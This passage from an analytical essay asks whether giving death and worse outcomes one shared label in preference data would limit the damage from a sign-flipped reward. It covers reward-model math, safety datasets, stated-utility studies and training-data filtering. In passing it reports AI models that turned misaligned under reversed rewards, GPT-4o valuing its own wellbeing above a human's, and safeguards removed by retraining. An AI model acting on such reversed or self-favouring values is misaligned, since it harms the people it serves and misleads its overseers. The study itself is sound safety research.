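The label makes a large difference to the worst category, but the reversed model still writes something bad 80% of the time. It still favors bad texts over good ones but no longer favors some bad texts over others, so it writes them in their original proportions. Approval of torture is still 80 times as common as before the flip. The actual bug was close to this case, because the instructions already put all sexually explicit and offensive text in one strongly negative category, and the model went directly to producing such text.

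Even this benefit depends on equal scores, which equal labels don't guarantee. In another experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a program on product reviews labelled only positive or negative, and used its confidence that a text was positive as the reward. The rewards therefore covered a continuous range, and a reversed system would favor the texts that the program rated most likely to be negative.

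Retraining on reversed data doesn't require information about severity. Puri and Prakash's labels recorded only which of two answers was better, and 1,000 of them were enough to cause the reversal. If a dataset recorded death and torture as a tie, swapping its labels would leave the tie unchanged, so it would not directly teach a model to prefer torture. But the reversal spread to fields that were not in the training data, and it might also spread to pairs that nobody had ranked. Puri and Prakash didn't test pairs in which both answers were harmful.

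None of these cases involved outcomes worse than death. The labellers in 2019 judged the mood of short passages. Some of the medical advice could have killed a patient, but death was never compared with anything worse. The cases show that systems can come to favour what was marked as bad in training, but not how they would choose among the worst outcomes.

Coarser labels would probably give the least protection against a broad change of character. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had never had safety training. The GPT-4o version became about as misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o, and in the experiments with reversed rewards, the o3-mini version became more misaligned than ordinary o3-mini. If the malicious characters come from the original training text, as Wang and colleagues suggest, leaving distinctions out of later safety labels won't remove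 them.

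## What preference datasets and reward models record about very bad outcomes

In ordinary preference data, annotators' choices show clearly that an answer is bad but give little information about how bad it is, and developers usually discard part of that information before training. Some datasets do rank one atrocity against another, however, and a reward model may learn a ranking that nobody recorded. Giving death and everything worse a single label would therefore remove little information from ordinary preference data, and it might not prevent a reward model from ranking those outcomes.

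### When nearly everyone makes the same choice

Suppose an answer that would get someone killed scores 4 points below a harmless answer, and one that would lead to prolonged torture scores 8 points below the harmless answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the lower-scoring of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the gap between the scores.

| Gap | Reversed choices per 1,000 | Chance that five annotators all pick the better answer |
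|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 21% |
| 2 | 119 | 53% |
| 4 | 18 | 91% |
| 8 | 0.34 | 99.8% |
| 12 | 0.006 | over 99.99% |

Five annotators will probably all reject both bad answers, so their choices can't distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 8. A thousand annotators could, but they would struggle to distinguish 8 from 12, because they would most likely all reject the bad answer in either case.

Annotators also make mistakes. If 2% of their choices are mistakes, a true gap of 8 or more produces about 20 reversals per 1,000 choices and looks like a gap of 3.9.

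Labels that record only the winner make this worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created 100,000 artificial comparisons by marking whichever answer a large reward model scored higher as the winner, however small the difference. The labels did not record the large model's confidence, so the researchers had to rescale the scores of the models they trained on them. When the same option wins every comparison, the score gap that a reward model learns depends largely on how long it is trained.

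A developer could measure a large gap by using a series of intermediate outcomes. An 8-point gap can be divided into four steps of 2 points, each of which produces 119 reversals per 1,000 comparisons, enough to detect in a sample of ordinary size. This method relies on the model's assumption that gaps add up.

Near-certain choices can also disturb predictions about other pairs. Suppose annotators have compared both death and lifelong paralysis with torture, but never with each other. They prefer paralysis to torture 98% of the time and death to torture 99% of the time. One reward model learns the second figure as 98.01% and another as 99.99%, so each is only about 1% off. To predict the missing comparison, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds:

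odds(death over paralysis) = odds(death over torture) × odds(torture over paralysis)

In the first model, the odds that people prefer death to paralysis are 49 × 2/98, or 1, so it predicts an even split. In the second, they are 9,999 × 2/98, or about 204, so it predicts that people prefer death 99.5% of the time. Comparing everything with torture is therefore a poor way to find out how people rank lesser harms. The outcomes in this example are invented, but the percentages come from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper prints 96% rather than 99.5% for the second model, which is roughly the result of using 99.9% in place of 99.99%.

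Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on harmless preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, and the second beat a third at a rate that varied between datasets. No examples compared the first animal with the third, yet comparatively small changes in the data moved the trained model's preference between them from near 0 to near 1, although not always where the theory predicted. They conclude that developers must either accept this instability or weaken the near-certain preferences. Rankings of three or more options are less sensitive, but cost more to collect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives another reason to collect them, which is that developers can't identify the mix of preferences among annotators from pairwise choices alone.

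More recent work shows that the scores may even be in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who sometimes fall back on a default, such as choosing the more familiar format or the shorter answer. If 30% of annotators read two pieces of medical advice carefully and reject the dangerous one, while 70% skim and choose it because it is tidier, the dangerous advice scores 0.85 points higher. A Bradley–Terry model can fit such a default perfectly, so a good fit does not rule out this error.

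### Three levels of harm

Severity labels ask about badness directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, published one of the largest open datasets of this kind, with 265,000 pairs of questions and answers. Each unsafe answer has one or more of 19 categories of harm and one of three levels of severity:

| Level | Effects | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures |
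| Moderate | Noticeable harm to individuals, up to death | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as large-scale casualties | National or international resources |

The severity levels depend mainly on how many people suffer and who has to respond. By these definitions, murdering one person and torturing one person for years are both moderate harms, as is bribing an official, which is one of the paper's own examples. The guidelines rate advice to beat up a classmate with an iron rod as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. The scheme does not distinguish death from outcomes that are worse for the person who suffers them.

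A team of 28 full-time annotators assigned the labels after seeing GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis. Agreement between GPT-4, the annotators, their inspectors, the project manager and the researchers ranged from 82% to 88%. These figures cover the inspections as a whole, not severity alone. The shared suggestions from GPT-4 probably increased agreement.

Ji and colleagues used the levels to build a moderation model that sorts unsafe answers by severity. It was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe answers, and 85% accurate when it also had to assign the severity level. It recognised 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones.

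When Ji and colleagues trained language models, they didn't use the levels. They trained a cost model, which is a reward model for harm with higher scores for worse answers. It learned from the order of each pair and from a sign s, which is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. An answer with cost C adds this term to the training loss:

log(1 + e^(−s × C))

The term pushes the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it. This gives the scale a zero point, which ordinary reward scores lack, but that zero marks the border between safe and unsafe answers, not death. Once a harmful answer scores 4 or more, the term has almost no further effect, so any difference in score between bad and far worse answers has to come from how the answers in each pair are ranked.

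The annotators did provide that order, because they had to mark the safer of two answers even when both had the same level, unless the answers were very similar. In one example, two answers labeled severe both explain how to steal classified information from a government database, and the annotators marked the second as less harmful. The cost model's scores also tracked separate graded safety ratings from people, although no grades went into its training. Merging the three levels into one would therefore change the moderation model but leave the cost model unchanged.

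### How much better is "much better"?

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta turned each mark into a margin m and trained the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At a gap of 4, the ordinary loss has almost stopped pushing the scores apart, since the push is proportional to 0.018. With a margin of 3, the same pair counts as if the gap were 1, and the push is 0.27, about 15 times as strong. Margins can therefore restore some of the differences that unanimous choices hide.

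Annotators' ratings of how much better one answer is than another have a ceiling. A pair might get the top rating whether it sets a helpful answer against an insult or against instructions for torture. The ratings also don't measure how bad either answer is, so two sets of torture instructions may differ only "negligibly". Meta's safety reward model was most reliable where annotators saw the largest differences, choosing the answer they preferred in 94% of pairs with the top rating and 55% of those with the lowest.

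*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped margins because they helped less as the data grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins alone added little for pairs with a strong preference, whose scores already differed widely. Lambert notes that most developers reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected".

Developers still collect ratings of how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, rated from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It has almost nothing about terrible outcomes because the team filtered out potentially unsafe material. They also removed any comparison in which an annotator marked neither answer as valid.

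The processing also removes strong minority views. Three to five annotators rated each comparison, and the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most. Suppose four annotators rate the second answer slightly better (1), while the fifth rates the first much better (−3) because the second could get someone killed. The three remaining ratings are all 1, so the dataset records a slight preference for the dangerous answer. Averaging all five ratings would give 0.2, which rounds to a tie.

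Some filtering is understandable because annotators often disagree about how strong a preference is. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), agreement on the raw ratings was 0.489, where 1 is perfect, and 22% of comparisons ended as ties. Filtering raised agreement to 0.878. Ratings also differed between the two companies that supplied annotators for the newer dataset. Ratings from Scale AI were mostly around 2 in either direction, while those from Translated clustered near 0. The companies may have trained their staff differently, or Translated's questions may have been easier. Either way, "much better" has no fixed meaning that a developer could convert into a distance below death.

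### One person's grave harm

When developers pool people's choices, they lose information about how strong each preference is, even if every choice is accurate. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about dieting with strict rules or with general advice. Four out of five people mildly prefer the strict rules, valuing them at 1 and the general advice at 0. The fifth has an eating disorder and values the strict rules at −50. The average value of the strict rules is −9.2, but they win 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them 1.39 points higher than the general advice. That gap would be the same if the fifth person valued the strict rules at −0.1.

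Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on such data produces a reward model that ranks answers by their *Borda count* if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The Borda count is also a voting rule, which gives candidates more points for a higher place on a voter's list.

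With only two answers, the majority decides. With more answers, the intensity of a preference can affect the result indirectly. Suppose four people still rank the strict rules just above the general advice, but the fifth ranks the general advice first and the strict rules last, with other answers in between. The four give the strict rules a lead of 4 wins. The fifth gives the general advice a lead of one win, plus one for every answer in between. With three such answers they tie, and with four the general advice comes out ahead. Whether the reward model protects the fifth person therefore depends on how many intermediate answers the developer happened to include. Even then, the ranking can't record how bad the fifth person thinks the strict rules are, beyond placing them last.

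Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover the ranking if people's values for every answer are spread around the average in the same way. An answer that gravely harms a few people breaks this condition, because people's values for it vary far more than their values for a harmless answer.

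They don't conclude that extreme values should always count in full. Giving great weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, because a few people could dominate the result, as a few answers of −39 dominated the British averages. Voters can also gain by exaggerating under a Borda count. An annotator who wants to defeat a popular answer can rank it below answers they consider far worse, which would especially corrupt the bottom of the ranking.

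Coarse labels would reduce the influence of the person who suffers most. If the fifth person considered both diets worse than death, a developer who used one label for all such outcomes would record a tie. If the tie counted as half a vote for each side, support for the strict rules would rise from 80% to 90%.

### Bounds inside training

A developer can also leave the data alone and limit the scores. *Clipping* truncates the scores at a floor. *Squashing* applies a curve that flattens out, such as L × tanh(r/L), which keeps every score between −L and L. Here are both with a limit of 3:

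| Original score | Clipped at −3 | Squashed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| −3 | −3 | −2.28 |
| −5 | −3 | −2.79 |
| −9 | −3 | −2.99 |

Under the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, with a penalty weight of 0.5, the original scores make the trained model avoid the worst text, at −9, about 3,000 times as strongly as the second worst, at −5. With squashed scores the factor is only 1.5, and with clipped scores it is 1, so the model avoids both equally. After a sign flip, the model prefers the worse text by the same factors. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

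If the error reverses the scores before the program clips them, −9 becomes 9, and a lower limit of −3 has no effect on it. Only a limit at both ends, such as squashing provides, would still bound the score. The reward model also still produces the original score, so deleting one line of code would restore the distinction that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out.

*Pessimistic* reward models deal with a different problem, answers that the model overrates. Gao and colleagues found that when a system optimises a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls, because the system finds such answers. (Their "true" reward came from a larger reward model and not from people.) Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore train the reward model against the system that uses it. They look for the reward model r that minimises

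(average score of the system's answers − average score of reference answers) + β × (error on the preference data)

In each round, the system generates several answers and selects the one with the highest score. Training then lowers the scores of the selected answers relative to the reference answers, and the second term keeps the reward model consistent with people's choices. On a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

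This method could lower a mistakenly high score for a dangerous answer. It has much less effect on answers that already score badly, because the system never selects them. If a sign flip made the system seek low scores, it would depend on the scores that this training had checked least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried another form of pessimism. Their reward model estimates a distribution of scores for each answer, and they judge the answer by the 1st percentile of that distribution. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.2, so the second answer ranks higher because it is less disputed, even though it is less popular.

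The test used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32% when judged by its average scores, and for 13% when judged by scores from the low end of its range. It recognised helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model. Using a low score from the range gives more weight to people who object, as the lower quartile does in a health survey. It helps little in deciding which of two outcomes is worse when everyone agrees that both are terrible.

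The last approach is to train only on rejections. The developer collects bad answers and lowers the probability that the model produces them, without showing it better ones. The probability then shifts to other answers that were already fairly likely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, reports that one such method matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In another study it cites, training a model to unlearn harmful answers made it as safe as training from human feedback did, with 2% of the computation.

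Cheng argues that people can list what is wrong more reliably than they can describe what is best, and that prohibitions don't conflict. But prohibitions can conflict, since a rule against revealing private information and a rule against letting someone die may leave no permitted answer. A record of rejections doesn't show which rule matters more. It also labels very bad outcomes only coarsely, because it marks every rejected answer the same way. If the sign of the training signal were flipped, the model would become more likely to produce everything on the list, with no special preference for the worst items.

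### Three ways to coarsen a dataset

A developer who wants the reward model itself to treat death and worse outcomes alike has to change the data. Merging severity levels is the easiest option, but in PKU-SafeRLHF, merging "moderate" and "severe" would put bribery in the same group as a deadly pandemic. The cost model would also still learn which response in each pair was ranked as more harmful. Annotators would have to mark separately which outcomes are at least as bad as death.

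The developer could instead drop every pair in which both outcomes are below the floor. If the floor were at the border between safe and unsafe, this would remove 35% of the pairs in Meta's safety data for Llama 2, because both answers in those pairs were unsafe. A floor at death would remove far fewer.

Dropping pairs can also leave the ranking unchanged. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the data determine the scores as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Suppose 1,000 people compare a serious injury with death and another 1,000 compare it with torture. In the first group, 182 prefer death, which puts death 1.5 points below the injury. In the second, 18 prefer torture, which puts torture 4 points below the injury. Nobody compared death with torture, but the model puts torture 2.5 points below death and predicts that 92% of people would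 prefer death to torture.

Marking the pairs as ties brings the two scores closer together. If the developer adds 1,000 ties between death and torture to the data above, the gap in the best fit falls from 2.5 to 0.28. Some gap remains because the comparisons with injury still push the scores apart. More ties would shrink it further.

Ties only help if the training program uses them. Wang and colleagues include tied pairs in the published HelpSteer3 data but leave them out when they train reward models, so marking a pair as a tie in a pipeline like theirs has the same effect as dropping it. A more direct method, which doesn't rely on comparisons, would be to train the reward model to give every outcome below the floor the same fixed score.

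### Extending a pattern past the floor

A reward model must also score texts unlike anything in a fixed list. It might learn from milder harms that longer pain is worse and that two victims are worse than one. If it scores an hour of severe pain at −1, a day at −2 and a week at −3, it may score ten years far lower, even if the developer removed every comparison involving such long periods.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, under suitable conditions, Bradley–Terry training recovers people's preferences for the pairs in the data, but the guarantee doesn't cover other pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Length of pain and number of victims are such features, and they connect mild harms to extreme ones.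 Xu and Kankanhalli's model often developed a strong preference between two animals that no training example had compared, so a missing comparison doesn't necessarily leave a model indifferent.

An experiment could measure how far this goes for very bad outcomes. A developer would write several thousand descriptions of outcomes, from headaches to prolonged torture, and ask people to rank them. The developer would then train copies of one reward model on different versions of the data: the full ranking, the ranking without pairs in which both outcomes are worse than death, the ranking with those pairs marked as ties, and a version that gives every outcome worse than death the same fixed score. The test would use new descriptions of outcomes worse than death, with varied length and wording so that the copies couldn't rely on superficial clues.

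The test would need to measure how often each copy gives a lower score to the outcome that people consider worse, and how much lower that score is. With 1,000 test pairs, guessing would usually get between 47% and 53% right. If a copy ranked 90% of the pairs correctly but with gaps of only 0.01, the differences would have little effect in practice unless a later step enlarged them, whereas gaps of 4 would mean that the coarse label had failed. The developer could then reverse the scores, train a small language model on them and count how often it described something worse than death.

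PKU-SafeRLHF could supply some of the descriptions, but its published results aren't enough to answer the question. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank pairs of answers at every level of severity, so the cost model may only be reproducing those rankings when it gives a severe answer a higher cost than a moderate one.

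## What a language model knows without being told by labels

Yudkowsky's 2017 proposal describes a system that learns what is bad only from labelled examples, so it can't learn the difference between torture and death if the labellers never distinguish them. A language model has another source. Before it is trained on any preference labels, it has already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including survivors' memoirs, court records and letters from people who wanted to die.

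Whether coarse labels can still keep anything from a model depends on what "learning the difference" means. It could mean that the model knows how people rank outcomes well enough to predict their choices, that it reports a ranking when asked, or that the ranking drives what it does. One of these can be true without the others, in people as well as in models. A historian may know which punishments people feared most, and explain it in a lecture, without wanting to inflict any of them.

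### Predicting what people would choose

Some knowledge about suffering forms before any preference training. *The Pain Axis* (2026) searched language models for a pattern of activity that represents pain specifically, rather than bad experiences in general. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the pattern exists in 25 models, including base models, which are trained only to continue text. The pattern responds to harm aimed at the model itself, such as repeated rejection of its work, so it is only indirect evidence about what models know about human preferences.

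Survey experiments test that more directly. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions, and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this just by always picking the majority's favourite. If 70% of people prefer the first life in every pair, such a model agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

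*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of knowledge by comparing models' estimates of survey results with random samples of real people. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a sample of 20. Across 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls held after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points and a sample of 6 by about 20.

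Combining models hardly helps because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were only as informative as 25 survey respondents. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. A developer who used several models to check one another's judgements about terrible outcomes could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation. The models were also less accurate on surveys of populations that write less of the internet, such as those in Africa and Latin America.

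Models know less about how people differ. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in a European survey. The real participants' answers correlated at 0.44 with the estimated average for people like them. The correlation was 0.59 for synthetic respondents generated by one model and 0.55 for those generated by another, so they were more typical of their group than its actual members. That would matter for states worse than dead, because much of the information is in the share of people who prefer death. If 30% of a group put a state below death, a model that plays each member in turn might give the majority's answer nearly every time.

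Newer models don't reliably predict people's answers better. In *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 47 text-generating models answered a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of 100 real employees. In five of ten product lines, the newest release did worse than an earlier one. The best model scored 0.813 for similarity to the human data, where 1 is perfect, while a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.824.

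No published test appears to have a language model value EQ-5D states or any state worse than dead. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* is the closest work, but it does not cover states worse than dead. It tests how well GPT-4 predicts the choices of 50 synthetic patients between treatments that differ in survival, health limitations and cost. The synthetic patients were generated from the answers of people with a history of cancer.

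A better test could use the British valuation survey. Researchers could ask a model what share of adults would rate each of the survey's 102 health states as worse than death, then compare its estimates with the interviews. They would have to guard against memorised results, which may explain why the strongest model in Bang and colleagues' study was as informative as 345 respondents on questions from one famous American survey, but no more than 79 on any of the other six survey programmes. The test would not cover outcomes worse than 55555, and no survey shows how the public ranks those.

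### What models say they prefer

A model that can predict people's preferences may give different answers when asked for its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such questions to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, showed them in pairs and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They typically asked each question ten times and presented the pairs in both orders. Then they fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which every outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ²:

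P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for the other outcome, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. If each variance rises to 2, that falls to 69%.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the rankings exist before the model writes its answer. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for itself above one for a middle-class American. These questions used QALYs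 as a unit of wellbeing, so they don't show how the model would value a state of health.

Like all scales built from choices alone, this one has no point for death. Researchers who study models' preferences have begun to add zero points. *Social Priors* (2026) lets models opt out of a task and sets opting out at zero. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues that locates a zero between good and bad experiences for the model. Neither zero marks where death lies for a human being. Ren and colleagues also compared models' pairwise choices with their self-reports and found an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, so what a model appears to prefer depends on how researchers ask.

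Models sometimes choose option A regardless of what it contains. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count it as an even split, which makes the utilities fit better. If coarse labels had exactly the intended effect on a model's stated preferences, the model might choose between death and torture in this way. But a model that has a ranking and has learned not to state it could also produce an even split.

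A more fundamental criticism is that utilities can fit a fixed list of choices without describing values that extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared the versions of 100 outcomes with 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. With reasoning off, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 met this standard in 25%, 54% and 41% of cases. With reasoning on, they met it in 58%, 74% and 59%.

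The test is strict in that a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Still, reversals are common enough that it is unsafe to assume a model that ranks torture below death also ranks a year of torture below a month of it.

Disagreements are even larger when measured in prices. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or reject money in return for discomfort. The table shows the payment at which each model accepted half the time.

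| Model | Wait an hour | Go hungry for an hour | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €52.47 | €4.77 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | under €0.10 | more than €1,000 |

Mixtral would let a user go hungry for an hour for almost no money, but it rejected €1,000 for even a mild shock. Small changes to the question also changed the prices. Llama's price for an hour's wait was about €1 when the question was in English and more than €1,000 when it was in Chinese. Some of this variation is understandable, since the models had no information about the user's wealth or wishes. The pain scale also ended at the most the user was willing to bear, so the worst outcome the study described was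 still far better than anything worse than death.

All six models have since been superseded, and newer ones give more orderly answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied tests that economists use when nobody knows the right value. It had six models advise an American household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various levels of tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first answers, even at $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test that could be scored. They recommended yes less often as the tax rose, and their valuations were higher for larger improvements and for households with higher incomes. But those valuations averaged about four and six times those of real households.

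Alexander and Kling conclude that such tests show coherence, not correctness. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that estimate what a particular person would pay for flights and hotel rooms. For very bad outcomes, such a test would check that a model never rates two years of torture above one. If a single label for everything worse than death had worked as intended, the model would rate one year and two years equally.

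Training can change what a model says it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a Llama model play citizens with profiles drawn from American census data. They then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In another experiment, models answered as particular politicians, and the simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with those of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of Donald Trump.

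One model can produce many rankings of outcomes, depending on whom it is asked to speak for. Training it on labels that rank death and torture as equally bad might change the answers it gives as itself, but would probably not stop it from answering as a frightened prisoner.

### From a choice to an effort

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models use their utilities to make decisions, but the models only stated a choice and did not have to act on it.

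Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. Zhou and Ackerman compared the work each model did for outcomes it had ranked high with its work for outcomes it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

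The fitted utilities predicted the models' new choices with 94.4% accuracy, but these preferences had no detectable effect on how well the models wrote. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, because a plain instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%. When success would fund a harmful cause, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no cause. A general aversion to harm, which developers train into models, influenced the models' effort more than their detailed rankings did.

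Preferences have more influence when a model has to act on its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work, and more capable models had stronger preferences. Nothing in the training objectives explains some of these preferences. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that what models said they liked matched where they went in a virtual environment, more clearly in some models than in others.

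An AI agent spends much of its time choosing between actions, so Zhou and Ackerman's result is only limited reassurance. Most of the outcomes they tested were also numbers of lives saved. Researchers could adapt their design by promising a model that good work will spare a group of people either death or prolonged torture. Comparing a model trained on ordinary labels with one trained on ties would show whether the labels had changed the model's effort, stated choices, predictions about people, or none of these.

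### Taking the text away

If labels can't remove knowledge, a developer could try to keep it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They listed technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a second program to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

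O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the original and the filtered text. The models trained on the filtered text did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous material that didn't list the possible answers. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject. A determined attacker could train for longer but would need suitable text, and the dataset family used in these attacks cost more than $200,000 to make.

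Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt. When given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models could readily use it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text used together.

### Why suffering is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text gave worse results, and some filtered models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid.

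Knowledge of suffering is general and common. It appears in novels, histories, scripture, news reports and messages between friends. Filtering training data with a list of forbidden words would remove a sports report that calls a defeat torture, but keep a diary entry by someone who has stopped eating and given away the dog. Removing every account of torture would not be enough either. Nobody can work out a laboratory procedure from everyday writing, but a model that has read about toothache and broken legs can infer that more pain for longer is worse, much as a reward model may extend a pattern beyond its training examples.

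Retraining would also be easy, because any library holds plenty of suitable text. And an extortionist has to describe a threat to make it, which puts the missing information in the prompt. Filtering would therefore be weakest in one of the situations that led Yudkowsky to propose hiding the worst outcomes.

Keeping a model from learning about severe suffering would cause problems of its own. A doctor might ask the model whether a dying patient who can no longer speak needs more pain relief. The model would have to recognise a clenched jaw and rapid breathing as signs of distress and understand why leaving them untreated is terrible. Someone who writes to a crisis service at night that "everyone will be fine by tomorrow" may be planning suicide, but a model that had never read about despair might congratulate them on their optimism. An abusive partner may keep the passports, time each trip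 to the shop and answer the phone, which can look like ordinary household arrangements. A model can recognise this as abuse only if it knows what such control does to people.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could give trusted users access to a database of the filtered material. This might work for a virologist who knows what to look up. It would help less with the message to the crisis service, because the model has to detect signs that something is wrong before it searches. These drawbacks are predictions, since the *Deep Ignorance* experiments tested general knowledge, reading and common sense, not care for people in distress.

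### What the label can still change

Coarse labels change what training rewards without removing the model's knowledge. Developers have to apply them to the outcomes a model brings about, not to statements about those outcomes, to avoid teaching the model to lie. If a user asks whether most people would rather die than be tortured for years, an annotator should prefer the accurate answer, because rewarding "both are equally bad" would train the model to misreport something it knows.

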